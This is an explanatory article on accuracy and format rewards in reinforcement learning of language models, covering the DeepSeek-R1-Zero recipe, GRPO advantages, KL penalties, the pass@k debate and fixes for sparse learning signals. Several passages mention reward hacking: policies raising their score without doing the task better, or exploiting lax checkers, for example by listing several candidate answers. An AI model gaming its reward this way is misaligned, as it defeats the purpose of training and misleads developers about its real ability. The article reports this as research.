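# Accuracy rewards and format rewards in reinforcement learning of language and multimodal models

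## The two rewards and how they change a model

Accuracy rewards and format rewards are automatic scores that developers use to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. An accuracy reward is given for a correct final answer. A format reward is given for following a required layout, usually one that separates the reasoning from the answer. The broader method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because an automatic check, rather than a person, grades the responses. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, but also for questions about images.

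A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield many different responses. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *base model* is the model before this reinforcement learning began. In a training step, the software samples several responses to a prompt and gives each one a number, the *reward*. It then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make responses with high rewards more probable and responses with low rewards less probable. This adjustment, called the *update*, does not require worked solutions.

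### What each reward scores

The accuracy reward is 1 if an *answer checker* (many papers call it a verifier) judges the final answer correct, and 0 otherwise. The checker typically compares the response with a stored *reference answer*. The format reward depends only on the response's layout.

Suppose a policy is given the prompt "What is 15% of 80?", with 12 as the reference answer. Between "think" tags, it writes that 10% of 80 is 8, that 5% is 4 and that together they make 12. It then writes 12 between "answer" tags. The accuracy and format rewards are both 1. If the policy had added 8 and 4 to get 14, the accuracy reward would be 0 and the format reward still 1. If it had reached 12 but left out the tags, the format reward would be 0, and the accuracy reward would depend on how the checker looks for the answer. A checker that searches the whole text would find the 12, while one that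 reads only between the answer tags would find nothing and give a reward of 0. An accuracy reward can therefore require a particular layout even when there is no format reward.

Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning is sound, so the text between the think tags could be nonsense without changing either score.

The checker can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a wrong response that the checker accepts, such as a program with a bug that none of the test cases triggers. A *false negative* is a correct response that the checker rejects, such as "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2" and the checker compares the two character by character. A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question is neither, since the answer is correct. Small choices in the rule affect how easily these errors occur. In *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that score the steps of tool-using agents,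 the training reward is 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere after the reasoning. A response that listed several candidate answers would pass that check if one of them matched.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe

Most current recipes derive from the one used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the company DeepSeek presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. They hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model tries.

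Every question went into a fixed template, a few sentences telling the model to reason first and answer afterward, with the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. For mathematics, the accuracy rule required the final answer in a specified form, for example inside a box, so that a program could compare it reliably with the reference answer. For programming, a compiler ran the response against a set of test cases. The format rule paid for putting the reasoning between think tags, which the team wanted so that the reasoning would be easy to find and analyze. The two rewards counted equally:

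Reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the paper, lists the reasoning problems used in training: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 in bug fixing, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The need for an easy and reliable check influenced the choice of training data as well as the reward.

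DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model, a neural network trained to predict how good a response is, for reasoning tasks. The team had observed that such networks are prone to *reward hacking* in large-scale training, meaning that the policy raises its measured reward without doing the intended task better, or while doing it worse. Retraining the reward model would also require computing power and complicate the process. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, add that a reward model's scores become easier to exploit as training progresses. The later model DeepSeek-R1 did train on learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage, because the team found that more steps with the preference-based reward could lead to reward hacking.

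Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The limit on response length mattered as well as the rewards. When the team doubled it to 65,536 tokens at around step 8,200, both accuracy and response length jumped. The model's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, flaws that neither reward addressed.

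### From scores to an update

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If the policy nearly always solves a problem, one more success is no news, whereas a success on a problem it nearly always fails is worth reinforcing. Training algorithms therefore turn each reward into an *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse the response did than expected. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) gets its expectation from a second network, usually about as large as the policy, which has to predict the final reward from a partial response. This is difficult when the policy may revise its reasoning halfway through. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a *group* of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on groups of 16, with 32 questions in each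 step. The advantage of a response is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a group of eight responses has two correct and six wrong, and only the accuracy reward is used, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two correct responses score 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is therefore (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

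Responses with the rarer outcome get larger advantages, positive or negative. If one of eight responses is correct, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If seven are correct, the one wrong response gets −2.65. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update points from the average wrong response toward the average correct one, with a strength proportional to the group's standard deviation. For a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.433 when two responses are correct and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when four are.

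GRPO therefore works with outputs the policy already produces at least occasionally. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) links the success of this training to whether the base model already gives the desired behavior enough probability.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the example, each token of a correct response gets +1.73, even in a false start that the policy later abandoned, and each token of a wrong response gets −0.58, even in the sound steps before the mistake. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the Nature paper, argued that a reward on the outcome does not single out the productive part of the reasoning, so it is odd to conclude that the model has learned something about the process.

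The comparison within the group answers part of this objection. Suppose all eight responses are equally long and open with the same sentence. Each token in that sentence gets +1.73 in the two correct responses and −0.58 in the six wrong ones, which cancels out. Training then acts only on the places where correct and wrong responses differ. But this separation is only statistical, so a useless detour that is equally common in correct and wrong responses is neither encouraged nor discouraged. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step, but this requires the kind of learned reward model that DeepSeek later avoided.

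The checker's errors directly change these numbers. If it rejects one of the two correct responses in the example, that response gets −0.38 instead of +1.73, and the update makes a correct solution less probable. If it accepts one of the six wrong responses, the group appears to have three successes, and that response gets +1.29 instead of −0.58.

Many recipes add a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy's distribution from moving away from the base model's. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty can discourage a response that raises the reward if producing it requires probabilities very different from the original ones. A coefficient sets the penalty's strength, which was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The penalty for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also weaker because the team replaced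 the comparison model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which limited sudden changes but let the policy drift far from the base model over time.

Researchers have not settled whether the penalty for moving away from the starting model is worth having. In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) surveyed attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results and found several strong models trained without it. One of these projects, Skywork-OR1, directly compared training with and without the penalty and found that it kept the policy so close to its starting point that accuracy stopped improving. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and still reported substantial gains.

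### Other tasks and later recipes

This procedure can be used for any task, mathematical or not, if a program can score the result. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforced MLLM* how researchers applied rule-based rewards to models that take images and video as input, for tasks such as object recognition and segmentation. The table shows typical forms of the two rewards in four kinds of task.

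| Task | Accuracy reward pays when | Format reward pays when |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | the final answer matches the reference answer | reasoning and answer stand in separate tags |
| Code | the program passes the test cases | the reasoning is in tags and the program in a marked block |
| Visual question answering | the chosen option or short answer matches the reference answer | reasoning and answer stand in separate tags |
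| Object detection | the predicted box overlaps the reference box closely enough | the reasoning is in tags and the coordinates are in a form that a program can read |

Later recipes keep the basic scheme but change the amounts. A survey by Zhang and colleagues found projects that give 0 for a wrong answer and others that give −1. Under GRPO this makes no difference by itself, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or scaling common to the whole group. The relative sizes of the gaps between rewards do matter. DeepSeek gave accuracy and format equal weight. One replication described in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives +1 or −1 for format, and for the answer +2 for a full match, −1.5 for a partial mismatch and −2 if the answer is missing or unreadable. A full match is therefore worth 3.5 points more than a partial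 mismatch, and correct format 2 points more than incorrect format. Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, gave format only a tenth of the weight of accuracy. Some projects in Zhang and colleagues' survey drop the format reward altogether.

Developers have also added rewards for qualities that accuracy and format rewards don't measure. To counter language mixing, the DeepSeek-R1 team added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, accepting a slight loss in performance. Gurgurov and colleagues trained models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish or French, using a language reward weighted at 0.2, a repetition penalty weighted at 0.3, and a KL coefficient of zero.

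The preference for fixed rules has also weakened. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which trains agents for long research tasks, uses a fast language model to judge every answer and sends uncertain cases to a second model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a further extension to open-ended tasks, where a model judge scores each response against a list of explicit criteria and a formula combines the scores into one reward. This allows training on tasks that have no reference answer but makes the training depend heavily on the quality of the judge, a dependence DeepSeek had tried to avoid by using rules.

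## What a right-or-wrong reward asks for and what it leaves open

If the answer checker never makes a mistake, a policy's average accuracy reward on a prompt is the probability that it answers correctly. A policy that writes the same correct solution every time and one that varies among fifty correct solutions would both get the maximum average of 1. The accuracy reward therefore doesn't determine which correct responses the model gives, or how often it gives each one.

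The difference matters in practice. A developer who samples a hundred programs and keeps whichever passes the tests benefits from variety.

### The base model conditioned on correctness

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that a right-or-wrong reward does not determine a single best policy when a prompt has two or more correct responses. Any policy that never gives a wrong response has an average reward of 1. Any mixture of two such policies does too, so infinitely many policies earn the same reward. An algorithm that follows only the reward has no basis for choosing among them.

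One of these policies is a natural target. Take the base model, discard its wrong responses and rescale the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1:

p\*(y) = a(y)/A if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

This is the base model conditioned on correctness. If the base model wrote an algebraic solution twice as often as a geometric one, p\* does too. Among all policies that are always correct, it is also the closest to the base model in KL divergence. The proof is short. For any always-correct policy q,

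KL(q‖a) = KL(q‖p\*) + log(1/A)

The last term is the same for every q, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p\*. A developer can sample from p\* without training by generating responses from the base model until the checker accepts one. This takes 1/A attempts on average and requires a checker when the model is used.

With a KL penalty, the policy maximizes its average reward minus β × KL(q‖a), where β is the penalty coefficient. For any positive β, the single best policy is the base model with the probability of every correct response multiplied by e^(1/β) and all probabilities then rescaled to sum to 1. Because every correct response is multiplied by the same factor, their relative frequencies stay the same as in the base model. As β approaches 0, the share of correct responses approaches 1, so the best policy approaches p\*. At exactly β = 0, all policies that give only correct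 responses are equally good again.

The same β can produce very different success rates in different models. To make 90% of responses correct, β should be about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman therefore considers a target success rate easier to interpret than a penalty coefficient.

### When the target is out of reach

The paper illustrates the ranking of policies with a prompt that has five possible outputs, of which the first three are correct. The base model gives the five outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so A is 0.5 and conditioning on correctness doubles the first three probabilities. The table compares p\* with three other policies from the example. Its last two columns, calculated from the paper's probabilities, give the average reward minus the penalty.

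| Policy | Probabilities of the five outputs | Correct | KL from base model | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned base model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| One answer only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |
| Varied, with some errors | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Mostly one answer | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |

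The conditioned base model ranks first at both settings. Among the other policies, the varied one is best at β = 0.1, and it differs from p\* in only 7% of its probability. At β = 0.01 the varied policy ranks last and the single-answer policy ranks best of the rest, because with a weak penalty a few extra points of accuracy outweigh even a complete loss of variety.

Dymetman argues that real networks are often in this position. A language model can repeat one solution by giving a high probability to one token at each step. To reproduce p\*, it would have to weight every token by how likely its continuations are to end in a correct answer. Dymetman cites earlier theoretical work that found simple checkers for which no model of this kind can reproduce p\* exactly.

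The collapse occurs in a toy experiment where the outputs are the 27 sequences of three digits from 0 to 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last digits match. The policy chooses each digit based only on the preceding one, so the last digit can depend on the first only through the middle one. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the policy can produce by copying the preceding digit. At β = 0.1, 000 alone had 97%. The conditioned base model would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. Eight different random base models produced the same pattern.

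The policies that lost variety did gain accuracy. The policy of this type that best covered p\* was correct only 39% of the time, against 35% for the base model. A policy that could represent p\* exactly also collapsed under a weak penalty, so limited memory was not the only cause. That collapse was much smaller when training started from a solution found with a moderate penalty. Dymetman predicts the collapse qualitatively for large networks but does not claim a proof.

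### GRPO as an amplifier

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, asked where repeated rounds of GRPO lead if each round finds the best possible policy. The result has the same form as Dymetman's. Each round multiplies the base model's correct responses by one factor and its wrong responses by another. If p₀ is the base model's success rate on a prompt and p is the current rate, the next rate is

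p_next = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) × exp(−1/(βs))), where s = √(p(1 − p))

Here s is the standard deviation that GRPO divides by (the paper adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). With p₀ = 0.25 and β = 1, the success rate goes from 0.25 to 0.77, then 0.78, and settles at about 0.81. Mroueh proved that if p₀ is neither 0 nor 1, any value the rate settles at is higher than p₀. If p₀ is 0, the rate stays at 0.

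A half-billion-parameter model's average success rate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 21% to 37.5%. Mroueh also followed a few problems individually, and the success rate barely changed on those that started at zero. The theory leaves out clipping, the limit that GRPO normally places on the size of an update, and treats each prompt separately.

In this idealized theory, the success rate rises on every problem that the base model sometimes solves, and correct solutions keep their relative frequencies. If a trained model does worse on some of these problems, or favors certain correct solutions more than the base model did, the cause must be something the theory omits. One possible cause is that all prompts share the same parameters, so an update that helps on one problem can hurt on another.

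### The dispute over pass@k

Researchers usually show such a loss by comparing pass@1, the chance that one sampled response is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If training lowers the success rate on a hard problem from 2% to 0.1%, pass@1 falls by less than two points, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 23%. Pass@k therefore detects problems that the model now rarely solves, but not a loss of variety among correct solutions to one problem. For example, the policy with a single answer in the table above has a perfect pass@k.

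Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, opened the dispute by measuring both for trained models and their starting points in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models won at k = 1, and the starting models caught up and usually overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Many of the mathematics models had trained on correctness alone, so a format reward cannot explain the result. The team also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems:

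| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in held-out pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss in pass@256 came afterward, so a developer tracking only pass@1 would have seen no reason to stop training.

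Less random output explains only part of the drop in pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which evens out the token probabilities, until its output was as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse.

Critics replied that a high pass@k can come from guessing. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, point to a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. A program that picked among those values at random would have a pass@256 above 99.9%. They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the responses are correct. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and for large k nearly all the weight is on thresholds close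 to zero. On problems that differed from the training set, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered Cover@τ from 14.9% to 1.1% for the base model and from 22.7% to 12.0% for a GRPO-trained model.

Both sides agree that training made the model more reliable, but these numbers don't show that the base model's rare successes were guesses. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programs that pass a full set of tests are also very hard to guess, and the coding results followed the same pattern.

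In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a metric called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both the answer and the chain of thought, the written reasoning before it, are correct. Another language model judged the reasoning, and the team spot-checked its judgments by hand. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. Using a model as the judge made it possible to compare far more responses than anyone could read, but the result depends on that judge. If it more readily accepts reasoning in the style of a trained model, the base model will look worse than it is. Wen and colleagues also cite a separate project whose model improved on ordinary pass@k up to 1,024, with a persistent lead on a programming benchmark, so the decline that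 Yue and colleagues found is not universal.

### New skills or more frequent ones

Yue and colleagues hold that this training only raises the probability of successful solutions that the base model can already produce. Their opponents hold that it can also teach the model to solve problems that were previously beyond it. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so the base model would eventually produce any solution if it were sampled forever. The two views therefore differ only when the number of samples is limited. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their claim on sample counts that are practical for researchers, up to 1,024.

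GRPO reinforces only what it samples, but a model might plausibly still gain new skills by learning a technique on problems it sometimes solves and then applying it to a problem it never solved. Mroueh's theory excludes this by treating prompts separately.

The most direct test is to list which problems each model solves when given many attempts, because an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. The problems should preferably have answers that are hard to guess. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Yue and colleagues' base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Among about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not and failed four that the base model solved. Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the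 base model, and found them typical of what the base model wrote. The same result on more problems would be strong evidence that the reasoning was not new, but they took this measurement on only two.

Tracking pass@k during training can show when each effect occurs. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this while training a trillion-parameter model, far larger than those in the earlier studies, with an accuracy reward and a format reward. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper describes this as a phase of discovery followed by one of sharpening, which would make each camp right about a different stage. The sharpening is clear, but the early rise in pass@1024 could also mean that the model became more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, for example once in a thousand samples instead of once in ten thousand. Tang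 and colleagues themselves call the discovered abilities "dormant" and regard the knowledge from pretraining as an upper bound.

Adding solutions from outside has a much larger effect. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared ordinary training with a method that first finds problems the model solves rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, the model imitates a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems, then trains with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five starting models and three benchmarks, ordinary training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the new method raised it by 9.8. The stronger model supplied solutions that the weaker one lacked, so the reward alone did not produce this gain. For ordinary recipes, the evidence favors the view that the reward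 mainly increases how often models use their existing skills. Ring-Zero's early phase is the best sign that it may do more.

### Rewarding coverage

Some remedies change the objective to penalize abandoning correct solutions. Dymetman traces part of the collapse to the direction of the KL penalty. The usual penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so a correct solution the policy no longer gives adds nothing to it. The reversed divergence, KL(p\*‖q), averages over the base model's correct responses and grows without limit as the policy's probability for any of them approaches zero. Training on it requires samples from p\* or a good approximation, which take a lot of compute to obtain when the base model rarely succeeds. Dymetman reports that divergences closer to this reversed form gave more variety but somewhat lower accuracy in experiments by Kruszewski, Dymetman and colleagues,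 while Li and colleagues improved both pass@1 and pass@k by changing the divergence.

Another approach is to train directly on pass@k, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k for a problem that the policy solves with probability p. For k = 8, a small rise in p increases pass@k about 90 times as much on a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time as on one that it solves half the time. Training therefore shifts toward hard problems. A second way of solving the same problem still gets no extra reward.

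A bonus for correct responses that the policy considers improbable addresses that gap, but it did poorly in Dragoi and colleagues' comparison. On an integration task, a model trained with the bonus had a pass@1 of 44.0%, compared with 59.7% for GRPO and 49.7% for the untrained model. The best method on their other, harder test was KL-Cov, which preserves variety during training by applying a KL penalty only to the tokens most responsible for the loss of randomness. It had a pass@1 of 28.3%, compared with 17.9% for GRPO, and solved more problems than GRPO at both the 20% and the 80% reliability thresholds.

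## Keeping a learning signal when every attempt scores the same

All of these methods need some correct responses, and GRPO also needs some wrong ones, because every advantage is zero when all responses in a group score the same. Apart from any KL penalty, the policy learns only from *mixed groups*, which contain both rewarded and unrewarded responses.

### How often a group is mixed

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p, and the software samples G responses independently. They are all correct with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. In every other case the group is mixed:

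P(mixed group) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 90% | 99% | >99.9% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

This is why an all-or-nothing reward is sparse on hard problems. At a success rate of 1%, only about one in 13 groups of eight attempts gives the policy a learning signal. When the success rate p is small, the chance that a group of G attempts gives a signal is roughly G × p, so halving the success rate roughly halves the number of useful groups.

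A problem set's average success rate can greatly overstate how many groups will be mixed, with both correct and wrong attempts. If the policy solves half the problems 1% of the time and the other half 99% of the time, the average is 50%, but only 8% of groups of eight are mixed, compared with 99% if every problem had a 50% success rate. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that differences in difficulty never raise the share of mixed groups above what the average predicts. In their test of a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with groups of two, the average success rate of 32.5% predicted that 56% of groups would be uniform (all correct or all wrong). In fact, 90% were, because the model always failed on 57.5% of the problems and always succeeded on 22.5%.

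Responses sampled independently from one policy follow the formula exactly if p is the success rate on that particular problem, so the error comes from using an average success rate for p. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead calls the independence assumption optimistic, because responses in a group tend to fail in similar ways.

### The weight of rare successes and failures

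Dividing by the standard deviation does not help when every response in a group scores the same, because every advantage is already zero. It does change how much mixed groups count. If one of eight responses is correct, the division triples every advantage, raising the correct response's from +0.875 to +2.65. In an evenly split group, it only doubles them. Other things being equal, a group with a single success affects the policy 66% as strongly as an evenly split one, compared with 44% without the division.

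A single failure among seven successes gets an equally large boost in the negative direction. Zhou and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through GRPO training and found that most advantages shrank toward zero as accuracy rose, while the remaining failures received large negative ones. The extra weight helps when a rare success gives the policy a working method to learn from, but it is harder to justify when a rare failure is a chance error on a problem the policy has effectively solved.

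### Measured losses of signal

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions about heart conditions. A judge model checked each response against a list of criteria, such as whether it advised emergency care for chest pain. Training ran for 1,000 steps, each with six responses to one question. The team then rescored all 6,000 responses as if only a perfect one earned a reward, and just 21 qualified. In at least 979 of the 1,000 steps, all six responses would have scored zero. One response that earned 92% of the available points would have received nothing. The team reports no run trained on this strict reward, so the paper doesn't establish how such a sparse reward affects learning.

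He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about past conversations. The model earned the accuracy reward only when its answer matched the reference exactly. They used groups of four attempts, the most that fit on their single graphics processor. For several hundred steps, the accuracy reward stayed at zero, so the format reward was the only signal.

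A run can also lose its learning signal as the model gets better at its training problems. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 mathematics problems and saw the share of responses with zero advantage rise from about 40% to 69% as more groups became entirely correct. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. The missing signal could explain why accuracy stopped rising, but it cannot by itself explain the fall, since a group whose advantages are all zero doesn't push the policy in any direction.

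In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two GRPO variants at successive checkpoints. The share of training problems with no correct response had a correlation of −0.86 with a variant's test score, measured relative to the better variant's score. This is weaker evidence than it looks that such failures slow learning, because a less capable model would fail more training problems and score lower on tests even if they didn't.

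### Finding more mixed groups

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups and samples more problems until the batch contains only mixed ones. If a share u of groups is uniform, DAPO must generate 1/(1 − u) times as many groups to fill the batch. At the shares of uniform groups in Tan and colleagues' run, that is 1.7 times as many at the start and 3.2 times as many at the end. Every group in the batch then provides a learning signal, but the policy still learns nothing from the problems it always fails.

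Larger groups give a learning signal on some of those problems. In Nie and colleagues' main experiment on GSM8K, 200 steps of GRPO with groups of four raised test accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%, averaged over seven runs. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7%. The starting score is suspiciously low for a model with 9 billion parameters, since the half-billion-parameter model in Mroueh's experiment started at 21%. Some of the gain may come from learning to write answers in a form the checker can read.

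Doubling the group size also doubles the number of responses to generate, and the hardest problems need much larger groups than that. A group needs 69 responses to have a 50% chance of at least one success when the success rate is 1%, and 693 when it is 0.1%.

Sampling extra responses only for the problems that need them takes less computation. Zhang and colleagues' method, AERO, samples eight responses to every problem. If none is correct, it samples two more at a time until one is correct or the budget runs out. It also drops many of the wrong responses before the update, so it trains on about 4.6 responses per problem instead of 16. AERO used about 48% less total computation than GRPO with the same sampling budget and scored as well or slightly better.

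Developers can also choose problems that suit the model's current ability. For *Physics-R1*, a model trained on illustrated physics problems, the developer removed the roughly 22% of problems that the policy always or never solved. Zhou and colleagues rate each problem during training by its error rate and by the policy's confidence in its responses. They then repeat the highest-rated problems in the batch and give their updates more weight. They report higher accuracy than GRPO on twelve benchmarks at comparable training budgets. Both approaches need sampling just to measure difficulty, and the measurements go out of date as the policy improves. They also delay the problems that could most extend what the model can solve.

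### Hints for problems the policy never solves

A hint can turn an all-wrong group into a mixed one. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a second model receives the problem, one of the policy's failed attempts and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The policy tries the problem eight times with each hint. If at least one hint gives a mixed group, the best such group replaces the all-wrong one in the update.

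The danger is that the policy learns to use hints that it won't have after training. To measure this, the team compares how probable a correct response is with and without the hint. They define *hint reliance*, ρ, as the average over correct responses of

log P(response given problem and hint) − log P(response given problem alone)

If the policy succeeds with probability p_h when it has the hint, its success rate without the hint is provably at least p_h × e^(−ρ), where ρ is its reliance on the hint. For example, with a success rate of 50% and a reliance of 2, the policy must already solve the original problem at least about 6.8% of the time. Higher reliance lowers this bound and suggests that the policy succeeded mainly because of the hint.

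The hint writer therefore receives a higher reward for hints that produce mixed groups with low reliance. On one geometry problem, its 18-word hint was to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, and 13% of the policy's attempts succeeded. A hint writer trained without the reliance term used 108 words to set up the equations, and 38% succeeded. The shorter style led to better results when the policy was tested without hints. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.2% after training with the full method, 42.7% without the reliance term and 41.1% with ordinary GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.7 points over GRPO.

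Each step took about 2.6 times as long as a GRPO step for the larger model and 3.8 times as long for the smaller one, which failed more often and so needed more hints. The results don't show whether GRPO would have closed the gap if it had used the extra time to sample larger groups. The method also requires a worked solution for every problem, whereas an accuracy reward needs only a final answer.

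### Advantages that do not subtract the group mean

A simpler change keeps the uniform groups and gives them a learning signal. Nie and colleagues tested the *sign advantage*, A = 2r − 1, where r is the reward. Every correct response gets +1 and every wrong one gets −1, regardless of how the rest of the group scored. Training on a group of eight wrong responses then makes all eight less probable.

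Because probabilities must add up to 1, making wrong responses less probable moves probability elsewhere, and some of it goes to correct responses. The team proved that the average push from all-wrong groups is

(1 − p)^(G−1) × ∇p

where ∇p is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the success rate fastest. It is also the direction that raises pass@G. However, ∇p itself shrinks roughly in proportion to p. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the useful average is tiny, while each wrong response still gets a full-sized push. Most of those pushes are noise.

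With groups of four, the sign advantage reached 73.8% on GSM8K, compared with 28.4% for GRPO. Its seven runs ranged from 64.6% to 90.1%, and even the worst scored far higher than the best GRPO run. With groups of eight, the sign advantage's lead fell to 4.1 points (85.8% against 81.7%).

It is less clear why the gap at four is so large. The team calculates that, at a success rate of about 25%, the average update is only 1.4 times as large with the sign advantage as with GRPO, with uniform groups already counted as zero. They argue that learning depends on how many groups give a signal, and point out that another method that also uses uniform groups reached 45.9%, even though its average update is smaller than GRPO's. They did not compare the sign advantage with dynamic sampling, which would have tested this explanation more directly.

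AERO makes a milder change for groups whose scores are still identical after the extra attempts. It estimates the success rate as (c + 1)/(n + 2) for c successes in n attempts, so eight failures in eight attempts give an estimate of 0.1 instead of zero. Each failure then scores slightly below the estimate.

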